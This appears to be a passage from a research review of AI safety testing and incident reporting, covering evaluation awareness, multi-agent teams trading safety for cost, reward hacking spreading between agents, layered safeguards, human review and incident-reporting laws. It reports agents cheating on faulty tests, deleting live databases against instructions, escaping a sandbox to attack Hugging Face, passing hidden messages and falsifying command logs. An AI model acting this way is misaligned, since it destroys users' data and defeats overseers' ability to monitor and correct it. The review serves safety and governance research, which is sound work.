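Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. When Anthropic altered the internal activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to suppress its remarks about being tested, the model misbehaved more often in some scenarios designed to tempt it, according to *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026). But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment in which Knecht and colleagues inserted such remarks into the written reasoning of open-weight models or removed them, with at most a small effect on the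 models' answers.

Both findings could be right, because deleting a remark may not remove the recognition behind it, whereas altering activations might. But altering activations could also change other things, so the increase in misbehaviour may have another cause.

Li and colleagues note that a model may behave well in a test because someone is watching, or badly because it infers that nothing real is at stake, so test results can be biased in either direction. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator who declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

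### Testing one agent when companies use teams

Developers mostly test agents one at a time, but companies also use them in teams. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same job to a single Claude agent and to a team of nine, with one project manager and eight programmers. The job was to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500.

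No software could meet both targets. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so it had to treat at least 27:

(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445 per patient

The agents had to choose between safety and cost, and teams chose less safety than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and at most 5 for two less capable ones. When the job was to build a news recommender that avoided misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from a test of one agent, or even from a test of the same team on another task.

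Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else. Each programmer worked on one part of the software. Teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on patient data, and less likely to fix the harm if they found it. In the sepsis task, these differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. That figure may be too high, because the AI model that looked for these behaviours in the transcripts had access to each run's outcome. The evidence for this explanation was weaker in the recommender task.

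Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems. The best remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements first, make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system, and let that agent change any file. All the agents were Claude models, so the remedy may work differently with other models.

Bad behaviour can also spread from agent to agent. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. When agents running one OpenAI model worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of past work, 94% cheated after seeing a cheat that the system had accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

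Vaid then added an AI reviewer, which rejected 171 of 172 cheats. Tested on its own, the reviewer would look almost perfect. But 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat, which was nearly always marked as rejected. The agents could still see code in the record that passed the faulty test, which no honest solution could do. Hiding rejected code might therefore work better than labelling it.

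Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Cheating also varied by model, and Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts. Agents also copied one another in the Hugging Face break-in, where nobody had planted an example.

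### How much do extra layers help?

Three safeguards that each miss 10% of harmful requests together let only 0.1% through if their failures are independent. But they may share a weakness. If all three look for suspicious words, for example, and 2% of harmful requests contain none, at least 2% get through, 20 times as many.

Let m be the share that each layer misses, c the share that defeats every layer, and n the number of layers. If the layers miss the other requests independently, then

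share that gets through = c + (1 − c) × ((m − c)/(1 − c))^n

The formula makes it possible to compare improvements.

| Safeguards | Share that gets through |
|---|---|
| Three layers that each miss 10% | 2.05% |
| A fourth layer of the same kind | 2.00% |
| Three layers that each miss only 5% | 2.00% |
| The original three, plus a different kind of check that independently misses half of all requests | 1.03% |

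The different kind of check is much less accurate than the other layers, but it helps far more because it catches half of the requests that get past the others. A developer who measures each layer separately won't discover this. They need to run all the layers on the same requests and count those that get through every one.

Jiao and colleagues describe a similar weakness in companion apps, which offer users an artificial friend. App stores set age ratings, providers ask users their age, and content rules prohibit sexual material involving minors. A child who enters a false age can get past every protection that relies on it. Checks on single replies also miss dependence that builds over weeks.

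### Are some accidents inevitable?

People who study industrial accidents have long argued about whether more safeguards make a complex system safer. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Complexity lets small failures combine in ways nobody foresaw, and tight coupling makes the consequences follow too quickly for anyone to intervene. Extra safeguards can make such a system less safe, because they add parts that can fail and make the system harder to understand.

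Some AI cases fit this theory. Srivastava and Sah recount how a configuration error in new trading software at Knight Capital reactivated dormant code, and losses mounted faster than staff could stop them. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) quotes the company's explanation that its changes "had looked beneficial individually" but may have caused the problem in combination.

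Safeguards have caused failures too. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) analyses one developer's log of 118 failures by coding agents. The developer lists fixes that caused new failures, including an automatic update added to stop agents from editing outdated files. The misuse filter that made Claude Fable 5.1 easier to attack is a more serious example.

Many other AI incidents are simpler. PocketOS, for example, lost its database because an access key had too many permissions. Perrow's theory was not meant to cover such cases, since he distinguished accidents caused by unexpected interactions from ordinary failures of a part. The theory is also hard to test, because after an accident an investigator can nearly always find some complexity to blame.

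Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, were more optimistic. They studied organisations that ran dangerous, complex operations with few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. These organisations trained constantly, had people check one another's work and took small failures seriously. On a carrier's deck, even a junior sailor could stop a landing. However, the researchers had chosen organisations with good records, and a good record can be partly luck. The American handling of nuclear weapons also had a good record, but the political scientist Scott Sagan later found a series of near misses in it.

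OpenAI's new rule on pausing after severe alerts resembles the practice on aircraft carriers. Giving AI agents the same responsibility may not work. When Srinivasan and colleagues told every programmer in some teams to take personal responsibility for the safety of the whole system, this didn't reliably close the gap. Carrier crews also have years to learn how their equipment fails, while AI companies replace their models every few months.

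Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, criticises both theories. She argues that safety is a property of the whole system, and that reliable parts can still make an unsafe system. In her view, an accident happens when nothing keeps the system within safe limits, often because the person or program in control lacks accurate information about what the system is doing.

In 2025, an AI weapons detector at a high school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed him. Jiao and colleagues say no human confirmed the detection before armed police responded. But the BBC reported at the time that human reviewers had found no threat, and that the principal missed their message and raised the alarm. A better detector would make false alarms rarer, but the school also needed a way to make sure that a cancelled alert stopped the response.

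Leveson's view has the best support from AI experiments, because Srinivasan and colleagues made teams safer by changing who controlled the whole system, without changing the models. It shares a weakness with Perrow's theory, since an investigator can always name a missing control after an incident. It is more useful to engineers who look for missing controls before a system goes into service.

### Can people catch what the software misses?

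Many organisations rely on a person as the last safeguard. Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that people generally can't do what these policies expect, and that the policies may make governments more willing to use faulty algorithms.

One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion despite evidence against it. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists assess mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists gave the right rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

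Reviewers also need information that doesn't come from the AI. In 2023, a New York lawyer submitted a court document that cited six cases invented by ChatGPT. He had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it answered that they were. A search of a legal database would have shown that they didn't exist. Police have a similar problem when they ask a witness to confirm a facial recognition match, because the software chose the face that the witness is judging.

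Even an attentive reviewer can do more harm than good. Suppose software makes 1,000 decisions and gets 10 wrong. A reviewer who catches half of the errors corrects five. But if the same reviewer wrongly overrules 1% of the 990 correct decisions, that adds about ten new errors, and the total rises from 10 to 15. If the software had got 100 decisions wrong, the same reviewer would have corrected 50 and added nine. In general, review reduces the number of errors only if

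error rate × share of errors caught > (1 − error rate) × share of correct decisions overruled

Reviewers therefore have to become more accurate as the software improves. Review that adds errors can still be worthwhile if those errors are minor. Delaying a harmless email is much less serious than letting an agent delete a database.

Experiments broadly support this arithmetic. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people were better than the AI at the task, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

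How an organisation sets up the review also affects how well it works. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that people relied less on wrong suggestions when the design made them think first, for example by having them decide before they saw the AI's answer. Participants liked these designs least, so an employer that lets staff choose the design may end up with a weaker safeguard.

In a Swedish breast-screening trial with more than 100,000 women, one radiologist read most of the scans, and two read those that AI rated as high risk. This found 29% more cancers than the usual reading by two radiologists, with 44% less reading work. The trial shows that radiologists can do better with AI than without it, but it doesn't show how much they improved on the AI's own judgement.

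Green proposes requiring agencies to show that human oversight works before they rely on it. They could keep checking afterwards with a method from airport security, where software adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags and records whether the screeners notice. A company could likewise insert known errors into its reviewers' work and measure how many they catch.

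## Does reporting incidents prevent the next ones?

Reporting an incident helps prevent the next one only if someone finds the cause, fixes it and checks that the fix works. This seldom happens after AI incidents. Nobody seems to have measured how often known AI failures recur. Even in aviation, the usual model for AI incident reporting, it is hard to separate the effect of reporting from that of other safety improvements.

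### Where the learning loop breaks

Industries that learn from their failures repeat roughly the same six steps. Each of them can break down when the failure involves AI:

1. Someone notices and reports the incident. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. A company that relies on monitors alone would miss many.
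2. Investigators reconstruct what happened. After the Hugging Face break-in, outsiders could do this only within limits they had agreed with OpenAI.
3. They find the causes. News reports often say what an agent destroyed but not what it had read or which instructions it had.
4. The company fixes the causes. OpenAI's staff rebuilt the package service in July without knowing that agents were using it as a message board.
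5. Someone checks the fix. Waymo's cars still entered freeway construction zones after an update meant to keep them out.
6. Other companies learn from it. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, but Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) notes that it is unclear how they use the agreement.

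### Do the same failures come back?

Some reports clearly do prevent later incidents. In July 2025 a coding agent on the platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database, although its user had repeatedly told it to change nothing. Replit responded by separating its customers' test databases from their live ones, but this did not protect customers of other companies. Nine months later a different agent deleted PocketOS's live database, and in July 2026 several developers reported similar losses with GPT-5.6.

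*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) includes the Replit case among 487 records compiled from public sources. Its purpose is to help prevent repeated failures, but its data can't show how often failures recur or, in 390 of the records, whether a safeguard held. Measuring recurrence would require knowing how many chances each failure had to happen again and whether anyone had tried to fix it. Researchers would also need a rule for deciding when two events are the same failure, which Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem.

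Most failures without an attacker enter the registry only after they have caused harm. Of the 92 such records, which include the deletion at Replit, 87 involved real harm, compared with only five of the 285 records in which researchers disclosed or demonstrated a weakness. Security researchers look for flaws before criminals exploit them, and companies often pay them for it. Few people have a similar reason to publish a case in which an agent almost deleted a database. Such near misses may be common, but they rarely reach the public.

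Even a company with complete data may need a long time to confirm that a fix works. If a failure occurs with probability p per task, the chance of seeing none falls to 5% after about 3/p tasks. Suppose an agent used to delete live data once in 10,000 tasks, and its developer believes a fix has cut that to less than once in 100,000. To be 95% confident, the developer needs about 300,000 tasks in a row without a deletion. For a small company, a month without a deletion after a fix is therefore weak evidence that the fix worked.

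### What investigators need to find the cause

Ezell and colleagues divide the possible causes of an agent incident into three groups. System factors are the developer's choices, such as the training data or the standing instructions. Contextual factors include the task, the tools and the information available to the agent. Cognitive errors are mistakes in how the agent perceives a situation, understands it, makes decisions or acts.

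The deletion at PocketOS could have had causes in all three groups, and each would call for a different fix.

| Possible cause | Evidence that would test it | Fix if confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| System: training taught the model to finish tasks at almost any cost | The exact model version, so that investigators can run it again in the same situation | Change the training |
| Context: the access key allowed too much | The key's permissions and the hosting service's documentation | Issue narrower keys |
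| Cognitive: the agent mistook live data for test data | A log of what it read, wrote and did | Label live data clearly and require confirmation |

Public reports rarely contain this evidence. Kumar and colleagues could not establish the level of tool access in any of their 487 records. Ezell and colleagues add that public databases usually lack an agent's chain of thought, which can reveal its plan. In one test they cite, an OpenAI agent's written reasoning showed that it intended to cheat by skipping checks on its code. But the same research found that penalising a model for such thoughts can teach it to hide them, so developers who want to keep this evidence must be careful about training models on it.

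Logs also contain users' private messages and company secrets, so Ezell and colleagues distinguish between what belongs in every incident report and what companies should keep and show to investigators on request. This seems sensible if companies keep the logs long enough. OpenAI discovered three of the June 2026 cases only in August or September, so a company that deleted its logs after 30 days could not have investigated them properly.

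### Who must report, and when?

The main laws differ in whom they cover and how much harm must occur before a company has to report.

| Law | Who must report | What triggers a report | Deadline | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | A serious incident | "Without undue delay" | No routine publication |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, such as hiring software | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, usually 15 otherwise | No routine publication |
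| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | An anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Frontier developers with yearly revenue above $500 million | The same definition as in California | 72 hours | A yearly report by a state office |

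The wording of the Article 55 deadline comes from act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Paypers reported New York's deadline and revenue threshold in November 2026. The AI Office has been able to enforce Article 55 since 2 August 2026.

The start date of Article 73 is less clear. In 2026 the EU postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery, according to a European Parliament summary. The delay applies to the chapter that regulates high-risk systems, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Article 73 is in another chapter. But the postponed chapter also determines which systems are high-risk, so the reporting duty will probably have little effect before those dates.

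Article 73 could eventually help with discrimination, which incident databases hardly record. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* says that companies would have to report large-scale violations of rights, such as those caused by discriminatory recruitment software. A company would still have to detect the pattern before it could report it.

Penalties for failing to report also differ. In Europe they can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide sales, whichever is higher, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*. Amendments to California's SB 53 cut its maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a State Assembly analysis. The amendments also narrowed some incident categories to events that actually cause harm.

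### Why California did not require a report on the break-in

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm: death or injury from theft of or tampering with a model, death or injury from loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The Hugging Face break-in caused none of these harms, so only the fourth category could apply. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to elicit it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

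In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) consider it arguable that the agents deceived OpenAI, as the first condition requires. The second condition may also hold, because the test measured hacking skill and was not designed to elicit an attack on a real company. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reads the law more broadly, as excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena think the last condition is the hardest to meet, since the break-in injured nobody and caused limited financial damage.

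California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, reached the same conclusion. One of its deputy directors told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Later that month, Wijk and colleagues reported that some of the agents had falsified records of their own commands. This strengthens the case that deception occurred but doesn't establish that catastrophic risk increased.

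The timing supports Arnold and Llerena's main objection, that a company may have to investigate an incident before it knows whether the law requires a report. A lower threshold would avoid this problem. If California had required reports of near misses, OpenAI might have had to tell the state by mid-June that its agents had reached the internet, several weeks before they attacked Hugging Face.

An earlier report might not have stopped the attack, though. California asks only for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of a model. The reporting section of the law, which the legal site Counsel Stack reproduces, lets the office review reports and pass them on but doesn't let it order a company to stop a test. OpenAI's staff knew far more than such a form would contain and let the testing continue.

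In Europe, OpenAI did notify the authorities. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, argues that the AI Act required this but may not cover similar incidents in future. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that some lawyers think the law does not apply to testing because of an exemption for research. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the European Commission wants to know how many incidents OpenAI and Anthropic have had and how they changed their safety practices afterwards.

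### GovAI's seven proposals

In September 2026 the research organisation GovAI proposed changes to these rules in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. The table lists the recommendations and what each might have changed in the Hugging Face case.

| Proposal | Possible effect |
|---|---|
| Make companies report near misses | Regulators might have heard about the escape to the internet in May |
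| Cover training, testing and internal use | The break-in would have counted even though it began in a test |
| Require independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses | OpenAI could not have excluded its own safeguards from the inquiry |
| Make it easier to trace agents to their operators | Hugging Face might have known sooner who was attacking it |
| Specify which data developers must keep | Investigators could count on having the relevant records |
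| Try out legal protection for early, candid reports | OpenAI would have had less to lose by reporting the warnings in May |
| Make developers plan fixes, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons | Other companies could have tested their own agents for the same weaknesses |

One objection to incident reporting is its cost. AI companies have reportedly logged tens of thousands of agent incidents. If they reported 30,000 a year and an official spent an hour on each, screening them would take about 18 full-time staff. A government could afford that, but not a full investigation of each incident. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI for the limited inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in. Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple notice first and a fuller report later, with periodic summaries for less urgent events.

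Regulators may also learn little from more reports. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* warns that companies may treat SB 53's regular risk summaries as a formality. That is a reason to ask for better evidence about fewer incidents, but regulators can't choose which incidents to focus on if they never hear about most of them.

Companies also worry that a detailed report could reveal trade secrets or show attackers how to exploit a flaw. California exempts the reports from its public records law and must consider these risks before sharing them. But if a report stays in one state office, other companies can't learn from it. Officials could publish the cause and the fix while withholding the company's name and the details of an attack.

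The legal risk is harder to remove. After OpenAI disclosed the break-in, California's attorney general announced an investigation, as Mission Local reports, and the European Union demanded information. A company that had kept a similar incident secret would have avoided both, at least for a time. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes "safe harbours", which protect companies from liability arising from their reports. If the protection is too broad, a careless company could escape paying its victims by reporting promptly. A narrower rule would keep the report out of court but let victims sue on other evidence. American law similarly bars official air accident reports from use in damages suits.

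### What aviation has that AI lacks

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made almost the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly survived. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach the TWA crew, so it helped only United's customers, just as Replit's fix helped only Replit's.

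The crash led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots and others send reports to NASA, which removes the names. NASA has no power to punish anyone, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for people who promptly report unintentional violations. This protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and can compel people to provide evidence. A separate agency, the Federal Aviation Administration, regulates airlines and can order every operator of an aircraft type to make a repair before flying again.

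Parts of this system exist for AI, but in different places. California's portal accepts confidential reports from developers and the public, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. European regulators can restrict an AI system or order its withdrawal, but GovAI points out that the EU doesn't require independent investigations or make developers share what they have learned. In America, the road safety regulator can press for a recall of driverless cars and then check whether the repair worked, which is why the failures of Waymo's fixes are public.

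Aviation's reporting system also has limits that apply to AI. NASA says its voluntary reports can't show how often a problem occurs or provide a stable trend, as Kumar and colleagues note. A report can reveal a confusing runway sign, which may be enough to get it replaced. But the regulator needs other data, such as flight recordings, to know whether such problems became rarer.

### Has reporting itself made anyone safer?

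Reporting alone doesn't explain the fall in air deaths since 1970, because airlines also introduced instruments that warn pilots about mountains and other aircraft. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* draws on nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries. Such comparisons help governments design a reporting system, but they don't separate its effect on accidents from the effects of other safety measures.

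Peter Madsen, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley (2016) provide more direct evidence in their study of American airlines from 1990 to 2007. Airlines improved after their own and other airlines' accidents. They also improved after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after those without a clear warning. This suggests that companies can learn from one another's failures, though it doesn't show how much of the learning depended on a formal reporting system.

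The second finding is less encouraging for AI, because many warnings look harmless at first. OpenAI, for example, treated its agents' messages on a German wiki mainly as a research question. A law requiring companies to report such events would not make anyone take them seriously, so someone outside the company would also have to judge what those events could lead to.

Charitini Stavropoulou, Carole Doherty and Paul Tosey (2015) reviewed 43 studies of incident reporting in health care. They found that reporting could change procedures but found little evidence that it improved results for patients. Hospitals may have collected more reports than they could act on, and AI regulators could face the same problem.

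Publicity doesn't seem to be enough to prevent repeat incidents either. A New York lawyer became widely known in 2023 for filing false citations produced by ChatGPT, yet lawyers were still filing false citations in 2026. More lawyers now use chatbots, so the rate per user may have fallen. But the publicity didn't force other lawyers to check their citations, whereas an aviation directive requires operators to make a repair.

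AI incidents should in some ways be easier to learn from than plane crashes. Investigators can put the same model in the same situation a thousand times and change one condition at a time, which they can't do with a crash. If they find the cause, within days the company can update every copy it runs. But investigators can't rerun the incident if the company has withdrawn the model or lost the logs, and the company can't update copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

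AI also changes faster than aircraft. An aircraft type flies for decades, and a fix to it can keep preventing accidents throughout that time. Developers replace their AI models every few months, and a fix to one model may not carry over to the next unless the developer turns the incident into a test and runs it on every new model.

Existing tests leave out many known failures. Kumar and colleagues compared their registry with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 tests for AI agents that all involve prompt injection. Agents at Replit and PocketOS deleted live databases on their own, and an agent could pass every InjecAgent test and still do the same.
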